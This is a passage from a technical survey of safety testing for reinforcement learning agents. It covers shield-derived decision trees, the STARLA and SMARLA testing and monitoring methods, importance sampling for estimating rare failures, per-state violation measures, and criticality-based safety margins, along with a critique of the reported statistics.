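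The trees' small size depends on well-chosen quantities that the user defines. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one of these is the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. In the largest task, Rieder and colleagues found that another such quantity would shrink the tree drastically, but that defining it takes more knowledge of the task. Tree size also depends on the layout of the hazards. On random Frozen Lake grids, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4 percent of the grid and grew when holes covered 20 percent, because critical states are harder to separate from dangerous ones where several holes are close together. Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these trees, so the node count is only a stand-in for readability. Rieder and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

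An inaccurate model is a more serious problem, because a tree can reproduce the computed risks perfectly and still be wrong about the task. In the largest highway task, the threshold was zero, so the shield should have prevented every crash. A few crashes still happened during shielded training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to the model.

### Adding the learned policy

The trees describe the risk of the safest policy, so they are the same for every policy trained on the same task. In the robot example, the junction is critical whether the learned policy takes the ledge or the detour. Diagnosing a policy also requires knowing how often it reaches each critical state and what it does there.

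In Frozen Lake, the agent without a shield failed to learn the task and stayed in the safe area near its start. A tree of the critical tiles around the holes would describe the lake accurately, but an engineer would learn nothing from it about this agent's faults, because the agent never goes there. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states that the trained policy visits often.

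A first step would be to run the policy without the shield and count how often it picks an action the shield would block. The learned robot policy picks such an action at the junction in nine runs out of ten. But this count ignores how bad each blocked action is, and it misses all the small risks in the doorway example. Multiplying how often the policy visits each state by the excess risk of the action it chooses there, as in the performance difference lemma, fixes both problems and gives the avoidable risk that each state contributes.

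If a model is available, probabilistic model checking can also compute the policy risk. These methods calculate the probability that a random system satisfies a formal rule. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Fixing the policy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. A program such as Storm then checks the rule on that chain.

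*COOL-MC* (2026) applies this procedure to a learned maintenance policy for three bridges that share a budget. The policy had a 3.5 percent probability of a safety violation over the planning period, while the lowest possible was 0 percent, so all of its risk was avoidable. These figures are exact for the model, but the researchers made up the deterioration rates and transition probabilities, so they are weak evidence about real bridges.

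For models too large to build in full, the same software can build only the states that the trained policy can reach. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes this option in an analysis of simulated intensive-care patients. It also labels states with the results of explanation methods, such as which patient measurements the policy relies on, so that users can include them in the rules they check. The reduced model is enough to compute policy risk but not minimum risk. For example, the learned robot policy never takes the detour, so the reduced model would omit the one route that shows its choice was a mistake.

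### Rules from recorded runs

Most tasks come without a model. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA, a testing method that works from recorded runs instead. STARLA tests agents trained by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates are called action values, or Q-values.

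STARLA groups states by their action values, on the reasoning that the agent treats states with similar values as alike. It divides each action value by a chosen width $d$ and rounds the result up to a whole number. Two states belong to the same group if these whole numbers match for every action. With $d = 1$ and two actions, a state with values 52.3 and 51.8 belongs with one with values 52.9 and 51.1, because both pairs round up to 53 and 52.

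The rounding can group states in which the agent picks different actions, although Zolfagharian and colleagues say that the agent picks the same action in every state of a group. For example, a state with values 52.3 and 52.8 falls into the same group as one with values 52.8 and 52.3, but the agent would take opposite actions in them. A rule about that group could mix a good decision with a bad one.

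The experiments used two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and a violation occurs when the cart leaves its track. In Mountain-Car, the agent rocks a car back and forth in a valley until it can climb the right-hand hill, and a violation occurs when the car crosses the left border. STARLA represents each run as an unordered list of the groups it visited. It then trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict whether the run contains a violation.

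The forest's accuracy depended strongly on $d$. The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 distinct states. With $d = 1$, these formed 1,035 groups, and the forest classified 97 percent of the test runs correctly. With $d = 0.005$, there were 195,073 groups and the accuracy was 63 percent, about what a classifier would get by calling every run safe. With $d = 100$, only four groups remained, and the accuracy was 77 percent.

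STARLA then searches for failures with a genetic algorithm. It cuts two recorded runs at states from the same group and swaps their endings, and it occasionally alters a state slightly and lets the agent continue from there. It favours runs with a low reward, a high predicted probability of a violation, or near-ties between the agent's top two actions. Finally, it replays the promising runs with the real agent and keeps those that fail.

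With 5,441 executed runs, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failing runs in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain-Car, with 2,948 runs, the averages were 466 and 390. These counts exclude the random runs that the search started from. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included those runs in the budget, STARLA's lead over random testing fell to 25 percent in Cart-Pole and 11 percent in Mountain-Car.

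Failures were easy to find in Cart-Pole, where about a third of the random runs failed. The agent was weak, keeping the pole upright for an average of only 124 of 200 steps. Some of the failures STARLA counted also depended on a false observation. If the agent deviated from the planned run during the replay, the software gave the agent the stored state instead of the real one. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this as a stand-in for noisy sensors and report that the two states were usually similar, but a policy might not reach such a failure without the substituted state.

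To explain the failures, they fitted decision trees to equal numbers of failing and safe runs. In Cart-Pole, the trees' median precision (the share of flagged runs that had failed) was 98.75 percent, and their median recall (the share of failing runs that were flagged) was 98.9 percent. In Mountain-Car, the figures were 96.25 and 93 percent. Precision depends on how common failures are. If only one run in a hundred failed and the error rates stayed the same, the Cart-Pole precision would drop to about 44 percent. The failing runs also came from the genetic search and the safe ones from ordinary runs, so the trees may partly have learned to recognise features produced by the search.

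One of the Cart-Pole rules predicts a failure if a run visits groups 12 and 23 but not group 5. Nobody can act on that rule directly, because the groups are based on action values that Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge are "not easily interpretable". They therefore took the median position, speed and angle of the real states in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole leans far to the right. In group 5, the cart is right of centre but has room to recover, and the pole leans only slightly.

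They explain that the agent has no choice in groups 12 and 23 but to push right and run off the track. That is true only if the agent must keep the pole up. A fallen pole ends the run but does not count as a violation in this experiment, so the safest policy might let it drop. The minimum risk could then be close to zero in states where the rule makes running off the track look inevitable.

A rule fitted to failing runs can also identify the wrong place as the source of avoidable risk. In the robot example, every run of the learned policy crosses either the ledge, with a risk of 0.2, or the bad patch C, with a risk of 0.5. A decision tree fitted to these runs can separate them only by whether they visited C, so it would identify C as the condition for failure. But all the avoidable risk comes from the choice at the junction, and no recorded run makes the alternative choice there.

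### Warnings during a run

A readable rule is most useful before deployment. For warnings during a run, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the same grouping in a monitor. At every step, the monitor passes a list of the groups visited so far to a random forest, which estimates the probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor also computes a 95 percent confidence interval from the spread of the trees' predictions, and raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 percent.

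These experiments used better agents. The Cart-Pole agent lasted 193 of 200 steps on average, and a new highway agent avoided collisions for 29 of 30 steps on average. Each monitor learned from a few thousand runs, 215 to 279 of them unsafe, and then monitored 1,000 new runs.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of alarm | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
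| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 | 57 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first two results are very good. The monitor caught every violation with at least 57 steps to spare and raised few false alarms. The highway result is much weaker. The monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and at face value there were more false alarms than correct predictions. On average, three steps remained after an alarm, and sometimes only one. Zolfagharian and colleagues accurately describe the warnings as coming roughly halfway through a run, but half of a short run may leave too little time to brake.

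They also report a precision and a recall of over 96 percent on the highway. Both figures are averages over safe and unsafe runs, weighted by the number of each. Because 941 of the 1,000 runs were safe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a weighted recall of 94.1 percent.

Using the lower end of the interval made the alarms more reliable but later. In Cart-Pole, it removed all 11 false alarms and delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. On the highway, it removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms. Recording how often a run visited each group, instead of only whether it did, improved the highway predictions late in a run but raised the number of false alarms with the upper end to 67.

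The interval's width depends on how much the trees' predictions vary, divided by the square root of the number of trees, so adding trees narrows it without any new data. A narrow interval means that the forest's average is stable, but that average can still be wrong in a situation that the training runs did not cover. The monitor also ignores any group that was absent from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues found such groups rare in their tests and considered stopping the run instead, which would be more cautious where an unfamiliar state might itself be a sign of danger.

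### When the action values are wrong

Zolfagharian and colleagues state that SMARLA does not depend on how well the agent is trained, because it needs no access to the agent's internals. But it does need the agent's action values, which training determines. A barely trained network might give almost the same values to a state at the edge of a drop and a state in the middle of a room. SMARLA would then group the two states together, and no random forest could distinguish them, however many runs it was trained on.

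The method can still work when the agent's values are wrong, because the labels come from real violations. The forest can learn that a group is dangerous even if the agent overestimates its value, as long as states with different risks end up in different groups. STARLA's weak Cart-Pole agent met this condition well enough for 97 percent accuracy. Neither set of experiments varied only the amount of training, so it remains unknown how early in training the method starts to fail.

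Good training does not remove the problem either, because action values measure future reward, not risk. In the SMARLA experiments on Mountain-Car, crossing the left border carried a reward of −200, so the action values reflected the danger directly. If a warehouse robot could scrape a shelf without losing any reward, even perfect action values might be identical for a path that scrapes it and one that doesn't.

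The best group width also varies between agents. For Cart-Pole, it was $d = 1$ in the STARLA experiments and $d = 0.11$ in the SMARLA experiments. For Mountain-Car, it was 500 in STARLA and 5 in SMARLA. Retraining the policy changes its action values, so an engineer then has to rebuild the groups and probably choose a new width.

A more basic limitation is that STARLA works only for deep Q-learning agents and requires access to the model's internal logic, which is why *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) left it out of its comparison. Many other agents output an action, or a probability for each action, and have no action values to group by.

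*DreamTest* (2026), which predicts an agent's failures using rollouts generated by a learned model of the environment, also questions the data used for such predictors. It warns that labels recorded while the agent was still training may be wrong for the finished agent, which may succeed where its earlier version failed. This concern applies to STARLA because 611 of the 2,111 runs used to train its Cart-Pole classifier came from the agent's training phase, although STARLA favoured the later ones. *DreamTest* also warns that a search that starts from known failures may only find them again. It therefore reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures. Under this stricter procedure, it reports the highest average prediction accuracy on all three of its benchmarks.

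*ProbGuard* (2025) monitors agents built on language models without using action values. It describes each state by the answers to a few readable questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs and fits a Markov chain. In its household example, when the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, the estimated probability that the stove would be on in the next state was about 17 percent (31 in 184). The monitor can then use the chain to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

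This approach uses readable quantities, as the shield's trees do, and recorded runs, as STARLA does, but someone has to choose the questions. If they leave out whether there is a pan on the stove, the chain assigns the same risk to a harmless kitchen and a dangerous one. The chain also describes only the agent that produced the runs, so it estimates policy risk but not the minimum risk to compare it with.

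## Finding failures too rare for ordinary tests

STARLA and SMARLA learned from hundreds of failing runs, but a well-trained policy may not produce any. A tester needs about $3/p$ random runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that has probability $p$ per run. After $1/p$ runs, the tester still has a 37 percent chance of having seen none.

Finding a rare failure by random testing can take more episodes than training the policy did. In the DeepMind study *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The median agent of five fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. Training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes. They also tested a simulated racing car, for which a violation is hitting a wall. The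 median car crashed about once in 1,000 episodes.

The starting condition of each episode is the shape of the track for the car and a standing pose for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues took the poses from runs of another trained agent, leaving out every run that ended in a fall. That agent had therefore stayed upright from each pose at least once, which suggests that much of the risk was avoidable.

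### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The method relies on a failure probability predictor $f(x)$, a network that estimates the probability that a run from starting condition $x$ will fail. The true probability, $f_*(x)$, is the policy risk of the starting state. Evaluating the network takes far less computation than running the agent, so a tester can score thousands of starts and run the agent only from those predicted to be dangerous.

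Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on existing records of episodes from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often, so they needed no extra runs. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, since the median humanoid would fall only two or three times in 300,000 episodes. The same shortage of examples causes errors in cost critics. For each episode, the predictor received the starting condition, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions. It learned to predict whether the episode would end in a failure. The researchers discarded the earliest part of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for the car and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

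They explain the idea with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product, $g(x)h(\theta)$, where $g(x)$ describes how hard the start $x$ is and $h(\theta)$ describes how failure-prone version $\theta$ of the agent is. If an earlier version failed 100 times as often as the final one, its runs provide 100 times as many examples of which starts are hard. These runs are little help in estimating the final agent's overall failure rate, but the method doesn't need that rate. Multiplying every value of $f$ by the same constant changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the risk estimate described below.

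### Searching for a first failure

Uesato and colleagues drew a random batch of 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new batch until the agent failed. They drew new batches because a real predictor may be wrong about the start it rates riskiest overall. With a perfect predictor, running the agent repeatedly from that start would be the fastest way to find a failure.

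| How the tester picks starts | Car: median episodes to first failure | Humanoid: median episodes to first failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| By the predictor | 5 | 33 |

The search cut computing time from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes for the car and from 77 hours to 6 minutes for the humanoid, compared with random testing. Training the predictors added 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the humanoid. Including training, the method was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

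A simpler alternative is to rerun the starts that caused failures during training. This reduced the median for the humanoid to about 10,000 episodes. But it can miss failures entirely, as it did with one of the five humanoids, because an agent may have learned to handle those starts while still failing from others. For the car, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that the test could produce, and none of them made the finished agent crash.

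Searching more selectively worked better. Batches ten times as large reduced the medians to 3 and 11 episodes, while batches a tenth of the size raised them to 23 and 173. The predictor's highest scores were evidently reliable for these agents.

An engineer can debug a failure found this way. But the tester chose the hardest tracks, so a crash within five episodes doesn't mean the car crashes in a fifth of its runs. To measure the policy's risk, the tester has to correct for that choice of tracks.

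### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the correction with weights. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of start $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. A failure from $x$ counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ failures, so if a start is ten times as common in the tests as in use, each failure from it counts as a tenth. The estimated risk after $N$ runs is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

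where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true risk. This holds for any $q$ that gives a positive probability to every start from which the agent can fail. A poor predictor therefore makes the estimate noisier but not wrong on average.

The variance of a single weighted outcome is $\sum_x p(x)^2 f_*(x)/q(x)$ minus the square of the true risk, and it is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. If two starts are equally likely under $p$ and one is 100 times as risky as the other, the riskier one should therefore be tested only ten times as often.

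For example, suppose 99 percent of starts are easy and fail with probability 0.0001, while 1 percent are hard and fail with probability 0.1. The true risk is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0011.$$

The next table compares three ways of choosing the tests, assuming a perfect predictor. The last column gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 10 percent of the true risk.

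| Ordinary frequency multiplied by | Share of hard starts | Weight of an easy-start failure | Weight of a hard-start failure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random testing) | 1% | 1 | 1 | 91,000 |
| $\sqrt{f_*}$ | 24% | 1.3 | 0.04 | 14,000 |
| $f_*$ | 91% | 11 | 0.01 | 91,000 |

The square root reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 6.5. Using $f_*$ itself saves nothing, because the variance is exactly the same as for random testing whenever every start has some chance of failing. Only 9 percent of the tests then go to easy starts, and each rare failure among them counts as 11 failures, which makes the estimate erratic. The square root matters because the outcome of a run is partly random. If each start either always failed or never did, $f_*$ would be 0 or 1 everywhere and would equal its own square root.

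The predictor helps much more with finding one failure than with estimating the risk. In this example, running only hard starts produces a failure after 10 episodes on average, instead of 910. An estimate must also cover the easy starts, because they account for 9 percent of the risk.

Uesato and colleagues draw tests in these proportions by picking an ordinary start at random, accepting it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$ and discarding it otherwise. In the example, the tester would score about 77 starts for each one accepted, but would run only the accepted one. The tester also averages $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large random sample to get the constant needed for the weights. If the predictor overestimates or underestimates the risks, a power of $f(x)$ other than one half may work better.

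### Estimates for the car and the humanoid

Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the risk to within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability. The predictor reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 for the car, a factor of about 14, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, a factor of about 34. As in the worked example, these reductions are much smaller than those in the search.

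Low failure rates also make it hard to choose between policies. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at regular intervals during training. They ran 500,000 random test episodes in total, but 36 of the 50 versions never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. Using tests guided by the predictor, they selected a policy with more than three times the expected number of episodes before a fall.

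To check these choices, the researchers ran each version another 160,000 times at random. The failure rate did not decline steadily over training, and the final version was not the safest. Falls were so rare late in training that the agent had few to learn from. Average reward usually keeps rising during training, so it is a poor guide to which version fails least often.

### When the final agent fails in new ways

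The predictor works only if weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Suppose early versions of a humanoid agent fell mostly from crouched poses, and further training fixed this but introduced a fault in poses with one arm raised. The predictor would give the raised-arm poses low scores, so the tests would seldom include them.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method can then underestimate the risk, but note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates failure probabilities. A uniform overestimate cancels out, so it cannot compensate for a low score on one particular kind of start. As a better safeguard, their humanoid predictor compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data and returns a higher risk if none of them is close. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not with familiar ones that only the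 final agent handles badly.

They also point to the accuracy of their estimates. If the tests had badly undersampled any kind of failure, the occasional failure of that kind would have had a huge weight and made the estimates erratic. This is good evidence for these agents, but checking accuracy required knowing the true risk, which took 5 million random episodes to estimate for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Without such a reference, a tester may not notice a problem.

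In the worked example, suppose the predictor recognises half of the hard starts but scores the other half as easy. In 1,000 tests chosen by the square-root rule, about 137 come from recognised hard starts and only 4 from hidden ones. In about six evaluations out of ten, every failure the tester sees comes from a recognised start. The estimate is then about 0.0005, with an apparent standard error of 0.00013, so the tester would be confident in a value about half the true risk of 0.0011. The estimate is still unbiased, because in the other evaluations each failure from a hidden start adds more than 0.001 to it.

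The strongest reply is that random testing would miss the hidden failures about as often, with a 61 percent chance of missing them in a thousand runs, compared with 65 percent for the guided tests. However, the random runs would contain only about one failure in total, so the tester would know the estimate was rough. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods in parallel and using the random estimate if it is based on several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but gives little protection when failures are so rare that random testing finds none.

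### Newer methods for rare failures

One safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of the tests for ordinary starts. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share $\alpha$ of the tests from a suspected failure region and the rest from ordinary use. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$, and this cap allows them to prove an upper limit on the risk. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true risk is at most

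$$\hat{P} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample. The last term allows for failures that the tests missed, and it can be large. With 1,000 tests, half of them ordinary, and 95 percent confidence, it adds 0.017. A thousand random runs without a failure would already give a limit of 0.003, so the method needs many tests to be worthwhile.

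In simulated flights of a quadrotor drone, a million tests gave a limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for random testing. The true risk was about 0.0137. The gain was small partly because the suspected region missed some failures. The drone had a conventional controller, but the limit depends only on the outcomes of runs, so it would also apply to a learned policy.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train the predictor on the current policy's own failures instead of relying on weaker agents. Their simulated four-legged robot initially failed 3.58 times in 10,000. To get enough examples, they label the last few steps before each failure as dangerous and discard many of the safe steps. This distorts the proportions of dangerous and safe steps, so the scores rank situations by risk but are not probabilities.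 After six rounds of collecting risky cases and retraining, the failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000 with a switch that used the retrained policy only in risky situations.

These tests can also change the conditions during a run, such as the terrain at each step. A run's weight is then the product of its steps' weights, and this product can become extreme. A hundred steps with a weight of 1.1 each give a total weight of nearly 14,000. Uneven weights also limited a test of a physical robot arm. The estimated failure rate was 3.72 percent, compared with 8.53 percent for a policy retrained on randomly chosen cases. But the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only 12.44, making them roughly as informative as 12 equally weighted trials, so He and colleagues call the estimates imprecise.

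Another approach, subset simulation, needs no predictor but requires a graded measure of danger. Suppose one traffic scenario in ten brings two cars within five metres of each other, one in ten of those brings them within one metre, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The collision probability is 0.001, but the tester never estimates anything rarer than one in ten. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for automated driving, practitioners reported already using similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation. Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with subset simulation, saying that their failures were yes-or-no events, though the humanoid's lowest head height in a run might have served as a graded measure.

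Researchers now apply importance sampling to language models too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that the models' failures concentrate in parts of the input space. Its method repeatedly shifts the tests towards inputs that have failed, and mixes in ordinary inputs to limit the importance weights. The paper gives the ideal test distribution as proportional to the failure probability rather than to its square root, but this is correct only if each input always fails or never does.

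In agents built on language models, a rare failure can also come from an unlucky sequence of the agent's own random choices. Choosing the starting condition does not make such a sequence more likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues therefore alter the model's parameters to create a second model, generate the test runs with it, and correct for the difference between the two models (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). They evaluated this method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

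### Counting unsafe decisions

All these estimates require running the agent. If designers can describe a hazard in advance, there is a cheaper check. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, write rules that name a set of states and an action to avoid there. They sample states from the set, feed them to the policy network and report the share in which it picks the forbidden action. They call this share the violation. For $m$ sampled states $s_i$, a policy $\pi$ and a forbidden action $a_{\text{bad}}$, it is

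$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_i)=a_{\text{bad}}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Their robot steers using 11 laser distance readings and the position of its goal. One rule forbids moving forward whenever the front reading is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the other readings are. The researchers chose 0.05 because it is the shortest distance at which the robot can still turn away at full speed.

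The accuracy of sampling was checked against a formal verification program, which computes the share of violations over the whole set of states. Averaged over three rules and ten networks saved at random points in training, the program gave a violation of 76.5 percent, and 100 samples per rule gave 76.0 percent. The program took 157 seconds and sampling took 0.05 seconds. For a single network and rule, however, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Using 10,000 samples reduces this to about 0.4 points and still takes only 0.06 seconds.

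Marchesini and colleagues designed the violation as a penalty for training. In an environment not seen in training, policies trained with it had a mean cost of 17.9, compared with 25.5 for policies penalized only for collisions.

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) got a very different result in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared both penalties with a third, based on rules that their software, CROP, collects during training. They used formal verification to compute a violation percentage for each of five hand-written rules, and the table shows the sum.

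| Penalty used in training | Violation after training, fixed obstacles | Violation after training, moving obstacles | Mean cost in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 1.89 | 1.83 | 84.9 |
| Rules collected by CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.8 |

The policies trained on hand-written rules broke those rules less often than the policies trained on collisions alone, but their cost in the new environment was 35 times as high. Marzari and colleagues do not explain this, although they write that a lower violation maps directly into a lower cost. The robot may sometimes have got stuck against an obstacle. Collisions did not end an episode in the training environments, so a few bad decisions could lead to many costly steps.

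A low violation can also mislead because the samples cover the chosen states evenly, regardless of how often the policy visits them. Suppose a policy moves forward in only 1 percent of the sampled states, but these are the readings it gets in a narrow corridor that it uses all day. Its violation is 0.01, yet it may collide constantly. The measure also scores each action in isolation, so it doesn't count an earlier decision that brought the robot close to a wall at full speed.

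Hand-written rules also leave gaps. When Marchesini and colleagues used only these rules, an average of fewer than one rule applied to each unsafe state the robot encountered, so many of those states matched no rule. CROP fills such gaps by creating a rule after each collision. The rule covers states close to the one just before the collision and forbids the action the robot took there. CROP then merges similar rules. But the last action before a collision may not have been the mistake, as with a one-step rewind in the robot example.

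### One-step risk with tolerances

A different measure with a similar name scores an action by the probability that it leads directly to a violation. Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, use it in a method called ViGIS and credit the formula to a 2023 thesis by Nana. For a set $C$ of constraints, the violation measure is

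$$V_C(s,a) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \max\{0,\; P(c_i \mid s,a) - p_i\},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of constraints, $P(c_i \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state violates constraint $c_i$, and $p_i$ is the tolerance for that constraint. For example, a taxi service might tolerate a 0.1 probability of entering a high-crime area and a 0.5 probability of entering a storm. A turn with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 exceeds only the first tolerance, by 0.1, so it scores 0.05.

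Dividing by the number of constraints makes scores hard to compare between tasks. With no tolerance, a 10 percent chance of driving off a cliff scores 0.1 if cliffs are the only constraint, but 0.025 if there are three others that the action has no chance of violating.

Westley and Rens tested the measure on a simulated taxi in a grid with cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. The taxi moves in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The first version of ViGIS computes the measure for every state and action and allows only actions whose value is below a threshold. With the tolerances and the threshold at zero, it still averaged 0.71 violations per trial, all at two grid cells where a cliff and a high-crime area meet. Even the safest actions there have a 10 percent chance of a violation, so no action is permitted, and the software chooses the one with the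 highest expected reward.

Westley and Rens call these cells dead ends. The measure covers only the next step, so the move into a dead end can score zero. Stopping the taxi there prevented all violations but left it stranded.

The second version learns a score that includes future violations. The score is the violation in the next state plus a discount factor times the lowest score available from that state. Part of a dead end's high score therefore carries back to the moves that lead there. This version averaged 0.20 violations per trial. Its raw scores can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities of a violation.

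## Which moments in a run matter most

The checks by Marchesini and colleagues and by Westley and Rens score an action without playing the task through to its end. An engineer with a recording of one bad run instead needs to find the few steps, among what may be thousands, that affected how it ended. One way is to intervene by returning the simulator to a chosen step, changing what the agent does there or letting it try again, and comparing the outcomes.

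Two papers examine in detail which moments in a run matter most, one for agents that play video games and one for agents that write code. Both measure lost reward or lost task success rather than safety penalties, but the same methods would work with a count of violations.

### Replacing the agent's actions with random ones

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a moment matters by the damage that random behaviour would do there. The agent plays normally until step $t$, takes $n$ random actions, and then returns to its own policy $\pi$. The true criticality of the moment is the expected loss of reward,

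$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R],$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the random actions inserted. In Pong, a video game of table tennis, one random action costs almost nothing while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to recover. When the ball is close to the paddle, the same action can lose a point.

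To estimate this, Grushin and colleagues save the state of the game and replay it from there at least ten times, stopping when the estimate is accurate to within 0.2 units of reward. They count 459 steps of reward after the chosen moment, because at their discount factor of 0.99 later rewards have less than 1 percent of their full weight.

High criticality means that a mistake at that moment would lose a lot of reward, not that the agent made one. A bad decision can also have low criticality. In the walking-robot example, the learned policy takes the ledge at junction B, with a risk of 0.2. A random choice between the ledge and the detour has an average risk of 0.105. If a fall counts as a reward of −1, the criticality of the junction is −0.095, so acting at random there would be better. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low where the policy is poor. They considered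 using an optimal policy for comparison but rejected the idea because finding one is often intractable.

### From slow replays to a quick warning

Replays are too slow to provide a warning while the agent is running. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a proxy that can be computed immediately from the output of the agent's network. For an agent with action values, the proxy is the difference between the highest and lowest value. For an agent that outputs probabilities, it is the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probability. A large difference suggests that the choice of action matters, but the network's outputs can be wrong, as can the action values that STARLA uses.

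They calibrate the proxy against the true criticality. For each agent, they run 1,000 games and take one moment from each. Half are chosen at random, and the other half are chosen to cover the range of proxy values evenly, because high values are rare in ordinary play. At each moment, they record the proxy and measure the true criticality for $n$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They discard the 5 percent of moments with the highest proxy values, where data are sparse. From the rest, they estimate a limit that 95 percent of losses fall below for each proxy value and each $n$.

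The safety margin is the largest tested $n$ for which the limits at that $n$ and every smaller tested $n$ are within the loss the user will accept. For example, suppose the limits for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions at some proxy value are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. A user who accepts a loss of up to 1 gets a margin of 4.

Calibration makes a poor proxy less dangerous. If some moments with a low proxy value are critical, they raise the limit for that value and shrink the margin. This also causes false alarms, because harmless moments with the same proxy value get the small margin too. On moments held back from the calibration, the limits worked roughly as intended. In the worst case, the loss exceeded its limit 7 percent of the time instead of 5.

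The margins can still be wrong if the loss doesn't grow steadily with $n$. Suppose three random actions lose more than the user accepts but four lose less. The true margin is 2, but the calibration reports 4 because it never tries three. Grushin and colleagues call this gap error. One of their Pong agents showed a similar pattern, in which 32 random actions usually had a lower limit than 16. The random actions could leave the agent in a state where it lost a second point after regaining control, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. The margin rule handles that case because 16 is a tested value and its failure rules out 32. Closing the gaps would require testing every number from 1 to 32, which is about five times as many values of $n$.

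The experiments covered two games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, and two training algorithms, APE-X and A3C. The Pong agents played almost perfectly, so the test of whether margins shrink before a failure used only Beamrider, where the agents had intermediate skill. The table shows the average margin over 100 games for an accepted loss of 1.

| Agent | Four steps before death | Two steps | One step | Average over the game |
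|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| A3C | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 9.2 |

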